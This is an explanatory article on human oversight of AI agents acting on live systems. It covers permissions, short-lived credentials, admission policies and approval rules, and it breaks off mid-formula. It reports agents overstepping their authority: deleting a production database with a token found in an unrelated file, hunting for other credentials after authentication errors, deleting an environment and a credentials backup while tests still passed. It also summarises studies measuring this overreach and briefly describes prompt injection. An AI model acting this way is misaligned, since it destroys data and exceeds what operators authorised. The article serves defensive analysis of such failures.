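# Human oversight of AI agents that run code on live systems

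## Agents that run code on live systems, and the operator's job

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by issuing commands and reading their results. Organisations now run such agents on live systems such as databases, cloud accounts, and clusters (groups of computers managed as one). The operator is the person who gives the agent its task and is responsible for what it does to the system. Oversight is the operator's job, and it ranges from deciding what the agent may do to undoing its actions when something goes wrong.

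A small incident from Anthropic's internal log shows why these agents need an operator. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its coding agent's permission system, lists this among the actions the system should block, since the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could have belonged to someone else. The command itself was fine, and the user had asked for a cancellation, but the agent had no good reason to believe that the job was the user's.

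### From request to command and back

Between the model and the cluster sits the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and can pause or refuse them. In its glossary for Claude Code, Anthropic counts file access, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together among the harness's functions. One turn of that loop, with "cancel my job" as the request, goes like this:

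1. The operator types a request in ordinary language.
2. The model answers with a proposed command, here a query for the jobs on the cluster. So far this is only text, and the cluster is as it was.
3. The harness checks the command against its settings. It lets the command run, refuses it, or stops and asks the operator.
4. The harness executes the command with whatever credentials it holds. If those are the operator's own, the cluster receives what looks like an ordinary command from the operator.
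5. The output, a list of job names, goes back to the model.
6. The operator sees something on the screen: the raw output, a summary, a table, perhaps a panel with buttons. What the operator sees need not match what the model read.
7. The model proposes its next command, or the operator makes a new request.

Anthropic describes the loop as repeating until the task is complete, so a single request can set off a long series of commands. In the incident, the deletion followed the harmless query with no new instruction in between. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together, so an operator can't count on seeing when the agent moves from gathering context to making changes. The operator can interrupt at any point, but only if someone is watching.

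### What the commands act on

Many clusters run Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a set of machines. Google Cloud calls these machines nodes; they can be physical or virtual. Programs run on nodes inside pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes starts and stops.

People and agents usually send commands to the cluster through kubectl, a command-line tool. It turns each command into one or more requests to the cluster's central server, which validates them, applies them and returns the result, as Kubernetes' *The kubectl command-line tool* explains. A configuration file specifies which cluster kubectl contacts and as which user. That file can list several clusters, and one short command switches between them, so the same delete command can act on a test cluster or on the one that serves customers.

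Namespaces separate the resources of different teams or projects within a cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Namespaces*, a resource's name has to be unique only within its namespace. Two teams can therefore each have a resource called "reports", and a command that omits the namespace or specifies the wrong one can act on the other team's resource.

A storage claim (PersistentVolumeClaim) is a request for storage, say 50 gigabytes, which the cluster matches to an actual volume. Deleting a claim often destroys the data, even though it sounds like withdrawing a request. Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* describes a setting, the reclaim policy, that determines what happens to a volume after its claim is deleted. For volumes that the cluster creates on demand, the policy defaults to "Delete", which removes both the volume and the underlying storage. Kubernetes postpones the deletion of a claim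 while any pod is using it, but doesn't protect unused claims in this way.

In an invented example that recurs in later sections, an operator asks an agent to free storage in a namespace called staging, where a team tries out software before release. The agent lists 12 of the namespace's 40 storage claims as unused and proposes to delete them. One of the 12 belongs to a job that runs once a month and keeps its data there between runs.

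The agent's label is correct by Kubernetes' definition. Kubernetes' *KEP-5541* (2026), the design document for a feature that reached beta in version 1.37, specifies an "Unused" mark for any claim that no unfinished pod refers to. A monthly job has no active pod for most of the month, so its claim would carry the mark for most of that time. The mark shows when the claim became idle but not which pod last used it, so the operator would not learn from it that a monthly job exists. If the cluster has also cleared away the finished pod from the last run, as clusters routinely do, the safeguard against deleting claims in use no longer applies. The deletion then goes through, and under the default policy the data is lost, which nobody notices until the job next runs. Kubernetes explicitly leaves the decision to delete unused claims to administrators, which seems wise, but an agent with the administrator's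 credentials can make that decision for them.

### Why reviewing the code is not enough

Version control gives programmers a good way to check an agent's code. It keeps the old text, so a reviewer can compare the two versions and reject a bad edit. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code makes edits inside the project directory without a further check, partly because people can review them through version control afterwards.

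A command run on a live system offers no such second chance, because it changes the cluster directly and may leave no trace in the finished code. If the agent in the storage example also writes a cleanup script, a reviewer can approve every line of the script without learning that the agent deleted 12 claims while testing it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends applying changes to production systems from version-controlled files, and notes that one-off commands are harder to reproduce and audit.

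In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were rubbish, two were project files, and one was an old backup that held the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The automatic test for success still passed because the rubbish was gone, and a benchmark that tests only the finished work would give such a run full marks. Three of the four agent products they tried destroyed the backup.

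Qu and colleagues had to record both the agents' shell commands and their use of built-in tools for reading and editing files, because the built-in tools don't go through the shell. An operator watching only the terminal log would have missed part of what the agents did.

### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by cause. One cause is overeager help, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic blames this for incidents such as an agent uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

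An honest mistake, unlike overeager help, comes from misjudging the blast radius, meaning everything an action could affect if it goes wrong. The agent thinks a shared resource is a test resource, or that someone else's branch is its own. Deleting the monthly job's storage claim would be an honest mistake. Moving on to the next namespace after finding that 12 claims freed too little space would be overeager help.

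In what security researchers call prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them as though the operator had written them. An agent that reads logs and error messages all day has many chances to encounter such instructions.

Finally, the model might pursue goals of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this behavior.

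The company's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, but the causes differ in how much warning they give an operator. An overeager agent is solving a problem sensibly but has gone beyond what the user authorised, so its reasoning contains nothing hostile for the operator to spot. A reasonable explanation from the agent is therefore only weak evidence that the command is safe to run.

### How often agents exceed their authority

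Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the operator asked for or authorised. Agents do it often when researchers set up the conditions for it. Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill found overreach in 19.2% of runs (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*).

The study began with 44 documented cases of overreach from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, the researchers recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and the particular actions that lay outside it. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks. The agents worked in a sandbox of simulated services that never blocked the forbidden action and always left a legitimate way to finish. Four models, each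 at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing that model's verdicts and agreed with it on overreach in 97.

Every combination of model and harness overreached in some runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overreach was no less common in runs that completed the task (19.1%), and reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

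In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the pressure was a malicious instruction (17.6%). The ordinary pressures, all of which exist in any working cluster, included vague requests, out-of-date documentation, and a proper procedure that took more steps than an improper shortcut.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that asking made the agents safer, because the user was a simulation that always answered consistently. In 313 runs the agent both overreached and asked the user something, and in 214 of those every question came after the first unauthorised action. So by the time an operator receives a question, the agent may already have taken an unauthorised action.

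The 19.2% doesn't carry over directly to real work. The researchers built the tasks from known failures, put malicious text into 118 of the 286, and removed the permission limits that a careful operator would set. Routine requests on a well-configured system probably go wrong much less often. But the test could also have missed some failures, because the runs lasted about five minutes at most, while real agents may work for hours, and the judge counted only forbidden actions that the team had listed in advance. The figure is better evidence that current models don't reliably infer the limits of a request than it is a forecast for any particular cluster. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark that generates scenarios to draw out overreach in coding agents, reports overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The near-identical numbers are most likely a coincidence, because the two sets of tasks were created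 so differently.

The wording of the request and the choice of harness may matter more to an operator than any average rate of overreach. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. The rate of overreach was 0.0% with that statement and 17.1% without it. They treat this as a flaw in how benchmarks measure agents, but it also suggests that operators can reduce overreach by stating the limits in the prompt. They also found that agents in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between harnesses, including OpenHands, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. They gave the agents in every harness the same way to contact the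 user and blocked nothing, which may be why the gap disappeared.

### An agent that leaves changes to the operator

Some vendors design their agents to leave the decision to a person. Microsoft's command-line agent for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), its hosted version of Kubernetes, answers questions such as why a node has stopped responding. It runs diagnostic commands, shows which ones it ran, and recommends a fix. By default it only reads from the cluster. Microsoft says that changes to the cluster, even starting a pod for debugging, need the user's explicit approval. The agent inherits the permissions of the user's Azure login, though Microsoft's *Agentic CLI for AKS overview* also describes a mode in which it runs inside the cluster under a separate service account.

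Ahluwalia, Yin and Ghosh, in *Announcing the CLI Agent for AKS*, describe the agent as a first step toward the long-term aim of a system that repairs clusters by itself. They began with a person in charge because agents can misread measurements or act on incomplete data, and failures in production are expensive. Azure SRE Agent, a newer product, goes further into incident response. Microsoft also requires approval for its changes and keeps a record of them.

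Such a design gives the operator the final decision but not the knowledge to make it well. Microsoft warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it, and gives the example of an agent that blames a network policy for a failed name lookup when the fault is in a server further upstream. In the storage example, a read-only agent would likewise run its queries, present the same 12 claims as unused and recommend deleting them. An operator with approval fatigue, who has become less attentive after many such requests, might well approve the deletion, and the monthly job would lose its data even though every permission was set correctly.

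## Limiting what the agent can do at all

An operator who approves requests too readily does less damage if the agent's credentials don't allow the worst actions. Permissions, server-side rules and isolation limit the agent whether or not anyone reads its approval requests. Once these limits are set, the next step is to decide which of the remaining actions should wait for a person's approval.

### Instructions and enforced limits

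An operator can tell an agent never to delete anything in production. The harness's vendor can put similar text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Either way, the rule is more text for the model to take into account. The model usually complies, but it may stop following the rule in a long session or misjudge whether an action falls under it. For example, an agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one can delete it while apparently following the rule.

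An enforced limit operates outside the model. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the server refuses any delete command, regardless of how the model came to propose it. "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," said Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services, quoted in *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026).

Clear instructions are still worth writing because, as Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios suggest, they make an agent less likely to attempt something it shouldn't. But instructions can't block an attempt the agent makes anyway, and on a live system one attempt may be enough to cause harm.

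### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab largely agree on what the agent did.

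The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that grants access, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

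PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor's system prompt had rules of its own. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted these rules, said it had broken them, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its motives is poor evidence of what caused the action, but this one does suggest that the model had the rules available when it deleted the volume. The one rule it quoted at length forbade destructive *git* (version-control) commands, which don't include requests to a hosting company's API. Crane reads the episode as a plain violation and concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The rule's intent was surely clear enough, but how far a prose rule extends always depends on the model's interpretation.

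The founder and the hosting company disagree about whether the token could have been more limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and PocketOS's covered the account. Abdelwahab conceded that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

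Each of them is partly right, given the facts Abdelwahab reports. PocketOS could have made a token limited to staging, which would not have worked on a production volume. But these three limits restrict only where a token works, not what it can do there. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for a login method meant for third-party apps. Someone managing a live service's domains would naturally have chosen a token for the production environment, which might well have deleted the volume too.

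Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, in case the user changed their mind, but erased those deleted through its API immediately. The company knew of the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the delay applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API. PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old copy because its newer backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

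### A separate identity for the agent

An agent that runs under the operator's own login can do whatever the operator can do, and the server's log records its actions as the operator's. Giving the agent its own account lets an administrator set its permissions separately, find its actions in the log, and shut it out without locking out the operator. Kubernetes, for example, has service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people.

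AWS announced a similar product on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, the product will give every agent, including those started by other agents, a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS says the aim is to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit is far too loose for most tasks, because it would let an administrator's agent hold every permission the administrator has. KBY Technologies warns that an agent running under a broad role keeps that role's access whatever its identity, and that AWS had not yet explained how the new identities would fit with existing roles.

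Separate accounts add administrative work, since someone has to create them, review them and remove them when the agent's job is over. They also restrict an agent only while it uses them. PocketOS's agent got its access from a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had had at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and Amazon's reply. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

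The newspaper's sources blamed the way AWS had set up the agents. AWS treated them as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

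Amazon rejected this in a public statement. It blamed the disruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. The Decoder cites a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

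The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In both, an engineer's permissions were too wide and an agent was able to use them. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to fix the problem that way. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Kiro requests authorisation by default, and the accounts don't make clear what happened to that safeguard. The engineers may have switched it off or approved the deletion.

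Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. Peer review makes sense under either diagnosis, since a second engineer could have questioned both the permissions and the plan.

### A role for the storage task

Role-based access control (RBAC) is the mechanism by which Kubernetes decides what each account may do. An administrator writes a role, which lists permitted actions, and binds it to an account. The server refuses anything that no role permits. For the agent that is to free storage in staging, the role could look like this:

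```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: staging
  name: storage-cleanup-agent
rules:
- apiGroups: ["", "apps", "batch"]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events", "services",
              "configmaps", "persistentvolumeclaims",
              "deployments", "statefulsets", "daemonsets",
              "jobs", "cronjobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
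  resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
  verbs: ["delete"]
```

The first rule lets the agent read what is in the namespace, and the second lets it delete storage claims. Both apply only in staging. If deleting 12 claims frees too little space and the agent tries the next namespace, the server rejects its requests.

The role lists each kind of resource by name because an asterisk, the shorthand for "everything", would include Secrets, where Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens. An agent that can read another account's token can act with that account's permissions. Permission to start pods carries a similar risk, since a new pod can load the namespace's Secrets and run under another of the namespace's service accounts. The cleanup task doesn't require reading Secrets or starting pods.

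The role still permits the mistake that threatens the monthly job. The agent can delete any of the 40 claims in staging, because RBAC cannot distinguish an abandoned claim from one that is idle until next month. The mistake is avoidable, because the role lets the agent read scheduled jobs (`cronjobs`), and the monthly job's definition names the claim it uses. A careful operator would leave out the second rule at first, have the agent draw up its list, check the list against the scheduled jobs, and only then add permission to delete, by name, the claims left on the list.

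CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, recommends starting every agent with read-only access and adding capabilities "one verb at a time". It published a walkthrough of an agent that diagnoses faults inside a cluster with read-only access. If the model misdiagnoses a fault, the server blocks any change it tries to make. An operator may still act on a bad diagnosis, so the walkthrough's claim that such mistakes have no consequences is too strong. Its sample role also doesn't include access to storage claims or scheduled jobs. The agent doesn't need that access to diagnose a crashed pod, but without it, it could not have discovered the monthly job.

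How much a read-only limit hinders an agent depends on its work. At AWS, the team that runs the servers behind Kiro uses an agent to investigate production alarms. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, so the team loses little by restricting the rest. The same limit would hinder a cleanup agent more, because the few calls that change something are the purpose of its task.

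RBAC fails most often because someone granted a role earlier and forgot about it. Roles only add permissions, so giving a narrow role to an account that already has a broad one doesn't restrict it. A narrow role can also lead an agent to look for other credentials. An agent in Anthropic's log and the one at PocketOS both looked for other tokens after a problem with credentials. Narrow permissions therefore work only if the agent can't reach credentials with broader ones.

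### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential is a token that stops working after minutes or hours. Kubernetes can issue one for a service account, with a lifetime the operator chooses. If the token that the agent found in an unrelated file at PocketOS had expired an hour after Crane made it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Long-lived secrets also attract human attackers. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway and decrypted stored customer variables, the settings where customers often keep passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the breach affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that stolen keys were then used for roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. A key stored for an agent's convenience is exposed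 to the same kind of theft, although no agent's mistake was involved in this breach.

Expiry shortens the time in which a lost credential is useful. It doesn't limit what the credential can do while it is valid, and nine seconds is well within any practical lifetime. The main drawback is that a token can run out partway through a long task and leave the system in a half-finished state. Letting the agent renew its own token solves this, but then expiry protects mainly against theft and hardly at all against the agent.

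Railway offers a dedicated connection for agents that works this way. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the connection exposes only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still do damage if the set includes a destructive tool, and an agent that also has a command line can bypass the connection with any other token it finds, much as PocketOS's agent called the API directly.

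Some services don't offer credentials with limited access. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) explains that anyone with a password for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write all of it. Operators can't make the password read-only or restrict it to certain tables, and creating a new one doesn't disable the old one. To let an agent read such a database safely, an operator has to withhold the password and give the agent either a copy of the data or a small program that answers only approved queries.

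### Admission policies

When a request reaches a Kubernetes cluster, the server first identifies the account that sent it, then checks the account's roles. Requests that would change something then go through admission, where the server can examine the request's contents and the object it concerns. For example, a role can permit an account to delete claims in staging, and an admission policy can limit this to claims that meet some condition.

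In the storage example, the policy could block the agent's account from deleting any claim without the label `cleanup=approved`. The teams that use staging would label the claims they are willing to lose, and the owner of the monthly job would leave that job's claim unlabelled. The agent can't add the label because the sample role gives it no permission to edit claims. This is the only limit described so far that would save the monthly job's data even if both the agent and the operator believed the claim was unused. It requires colleagues to label their claims, though, and a colleague who labels all of them to save time removes the protection.

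Admission policies need testing, because a badly written one can block legitimate changes for everyone. Some clusters send requests to a separate program for checking, and administrators must decide whether changes stop or go through unchecked when that program is down. Admission policies don't apply to reading, so they can't keep an agent from seeing a Secret. They also govern only requests that pass through the cluster's server, so an agent with a cloud credential could still delete the underlying disk through the cloud provider's API.

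AWS is trying to make rules of this kind easier to write with Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026 that converts guidelines in ordinary language into enforced rules for agents. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, the service then uses automated reasoning, which is based on mathematical logic, to prove that an agent will stay within those rules. A proof would be a real gain, because ordinary testing covers only the situations that someone thought to try. But it can establish only that the system follows the formal rule. As KBY Technologies points out, enforcing a rule every time doesn't make it the right rule, and one like "never share customer data" is easy to write and hard to test. Similarly, a system could enforce "Delete only unused claims" perfectly and still lose the monthly job's data.

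### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the restriction, so it also holds for programs that the agent writes and runs. For an agent working on live systems, the main benefit is that a sandbox can hide credentials. If PocketOS's agent had been able to open only the files for its task, it would not have found the token.

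Sandboxes get in the way of ordinary work. Agents need to download packages, read shared configuration and contact other services, and each of these requires an exception. As exceptions accumulate, a frustrated operator may turn the sandbox off. Coverage can also be incomplete. For example, a sandbox around shell commands alone would not confine an agent's built-in file tools.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent working on a live cluster needs a connection from its sandbox to that cluster. The sandbox then allows both a harmless query and a disastrous deletion, because both are traffic to a permitted address. PocketOS's staging and production environments were both on Railway, so blocking Railway's address might also have prevented legitimate work on staging. Sandboxes are good at keeping an agent away from systems it doesn't need, but the operator has to rely on roles and admission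 policies to limit what it does on the system it is working on.

### Proposing changes through a repository

The agent can also do its work without any permission to change the cluster. In this arrangement, called GitOps, a version-controlled repository holds files that describe the desired state of the cluster. The agent edits a copy of the files and proposes the edit, a person reviews it and merges it into the main version, and other software applies the result. Argo CD, a widely used program for the last step, compares the cluster with the repository and changes the cluster to match.

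An agent that can only read the cluster and propose edits to the repository has to submit every change for review. Code review alone doesn't ensure this, because an agent with write access to the cluster could change it directly. The repository also records who merged each change.

This arrangement delays changes, and keeping everything in the repository takes effort. During an outage, waiting for a merge may do more harm than a hasty fix. The arrangement also works badly for storage claims, because Kubernetes often creates them automatically for the programs that need them, leaving no file to remove. When the claims do have files, the reviewer sees 12 short files being removed but learns nothing about the data on the volumes.

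GitOps doesn't guarantee that a person merges changes. In CNCF's walkthrough, pushing new source code triggers a build. A program checks for new builds every two minutes and writes the latest version number into the main branch, and Argo CD then installs that version. So anyone who can push code, including a coding agent with that permission, can change what runs in the cluster without a human decision. That may be acceptable in a demonstration project, but on a production system the repository should block changes to the main branch until a person approves them, and the agent's account should not be able to approve them.

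Reviewers may also fall behind. In *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*, Anthony (2026) reports that Josh Epstein of Coder, a company that sells development environments, believes agents now produce code faster than businesses can review it and argues for controls in a layer that agents can't touch. Epstein has a product to sell, but his worry is reasonable, because reviewing merges offers no more protection than approving requests if nobody reads them.

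### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it. The software has to enforce the rule, or people will skip it when they are busy. The rule protects against a mistaken or malicious individual, and against an operator who has spent an hour with an agent and come to share its assumptions.

If an agent proposes a change from its own account, the system may record the agent as the author and accept its operator as the independent reviewer. The only person who has looked at the change is then the person who asked for it. To keep the review independent, the rule should require approval from someone who didn't give the agent the task.

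A second person can also catch errors that limits on the agent would not stop. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the mistake, because it reached the live system through the engineer, but a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught it.

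Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. According to internal documents that CNBC obtained, a senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and, according to Fortune (2026), said that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

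Requiring a second approval only on critical systems makes sense, because each review takes up a colleague's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes 20 minutes, that one change in 100 would do serious harm, and that the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Reviewers would then spend about 67 hours for each harmful change they prevent. Leaving aside the delay, the rule is worthwhile if the average loss prevented is greater than the value of that time. Deleting a company's only copy of its reservations would easily cause a loss that large, but restarting a pod in staging would not.

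Whether the change is reversible matters as much as its size. When Railway began holding volumes for 48 hours after an API deletion, the likely result of a mistaken deletion became an interruption rather than the loss of months of data, provided someone notices in time. A second approval is less useful there than for a deletion that takes effect immediately. In the storage example, the monthly job might not run for another three weeks, so a 48-hour delay would probably expire before anyone missed the data. It would therefore be worth asking a colleague who knows the staging environment to check the 12 names.

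## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Permissions and admission policies prevent an agent from taking some actions. The agent can still run many commands that are right in one situation and disastrous in another, and no operator can read them all. Operators therefore write standing rules in advance that let a class of actions run freely, block it, or make the harness ask a person first.

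*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the harness checks the blocking rules first, then the allowing rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. An operator can then allow `kubectl` commands in general while blocking the deletion of namespaces. If the allowing rules came first, the general permission would let that deletion through. Actions that nobody thought of in advance also go to a person by default, which produces some extra requests but seems like the right default.

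### Sorting the actions

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how much damage it could do, whose resources it involves, and whether the operator's request covers it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out criteria for how far to automate an action and treats reversibility as the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversibility often depends on a setting that doesn't appear in the command. For example, if a volume's reclaim policy is "Retain", the volume survives the deletion of its claim and an administrator can recover the data, although the space isn't freed until someone deletes the volume too. A rule based only on the command would treat this deletion the same as one under the default policy.

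Blast radius can be just as hard to see, because the command to delete one claim differs by a few characters from the command to delete every claim in the namespace. In the "cancel my job" incident, the problem was ownership.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to write into a rule, because it depends on the request rather than the action. An instruction to "free storage in staging" covers deleting abandoned claims there, but probably not a team's logs, even though deleting those would also free storage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent changed other projects too, without breaking any rule.

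Applied to the storage task, the four questions give a list like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What could it affect? | Does the request cover it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List pods, claims and scheduled jobs in staging | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Yes | Run freely |
| Save a list of candidate claims in the project directory | Yes | One file | Yes | Run freely |
| Delete a claim in staging under the default policy | No | Data of whichever team uses the claim | Only if the claim is abandoned | Ask |
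| Delete a claim in another namespace | No | Other teams' data | No | Never |
| Read Secrets | No, the agent has seen them | Everything the passwords open | No | Never |

Many practitioners report that they already sort requests in roughly this way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81.3% were more willing if it had clear bounds. Deleting files made 69.2% less willing, and a request that didn't fit the task made 67.3% less willing. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or root access, which is full control of a machine (56.1%), but only 23.4% would never let it delete anything. That lower figure seems about right for cleanup tasks, which require deletion.

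*Builder, Defender, Breaker* raises two more considerations that matter on a live system. The first is whether a competent person could review an action before it has to happen. If not, requiring approval isn't an option, and the operator must automate the action or do without it. The second is whether an attacker could shape the information the agent acts on. An agent that deletes files because of something it read in a public bug report needs more supervision than one that makes the same deletion after reading the cluster's own records.

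Asking for permission is also different from asking for information. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when models ask before acting, scores the two separately. An agent needs information if it can't tell which of two files the user means, but it needs permission before it permanently deletes a file. If the agent asks which namespace to clean up and the operator answers "staging", the operator has not approved any particular deletion.

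### Two configurations in use

kagent, software for running agents inside Kubernetes, sorts actions by tool. The agent in its tutorial has eight tools for working with the cluster. Five of them only read, for instance by listing resources or fetching a pod's logs, and these run at once. The other three create, delete or modify resources, and a short list in the agent's configuration makes them wait:

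```yaml
requireApproval:
- k8s_apply_manifest
- k8s_delete_resource
- k8s_patch_resource
```

When the agent calls one of these tools, execution pauses and the user sees buttons to approve or reject the call. A user who rejects the call can give a reason, which goes back to the model so it can change its plan. The agent has a separate tool for asking the user questions. The configuration has no list of forbidden actions, but the operator can get the same effect by withholding a tool from the agent.

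This approach is easy to write and check, and it works however the model interprets its instructions. But it is coarse, because deleting a leftover setting in a test namespace triggers the same pause as deleting a production storage claim. If the cleanup agent deletes its 12 claims one at a time, the operator gets 12 similar requests. The tools that run without approval also need review. One of them exports a resource's full configuration, and that resource could be a Secret unless the account's role forbids access to it.

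Pegasus AI Studio, a website where scientists build and run workflows (long chains of computing jobs) on shared clusters, decides which agent actions need approval based on where they take place and what they could affect. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* that its coding agents may read logs and query documentation without asking, and may edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval, because a change to the agent's own configuration there could loosen its permissions. Almost every setup should include this exception, since permissions don't really restrict an agent that can change them.

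Submitting a workflow also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. A typical permission system would treat submission as another shell command, so turning off confirmation would remove this check too. A separate rule makes sense because one submission can start hundreds of jobs in the user's name on machines shared with other people. The rule doesn't seem to have slowed the work much. In one case, an agent found out why two runs had failed, rebuilt the broken software images with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow, which finished successfully less than an hour after the first failure. But the evidence is limited, because Studio's users so far have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

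According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex automatically approves operations inside its sandbox and asks a person only when an operation would reach outside it. This approach suits writing code on a laptop better than working on a live cluster, which is outside the sandbox.

### When a request is worth the interruption

Each request takes up someone's time, and many of them prevent nothing. Asking pays when

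**p × c × L > a**

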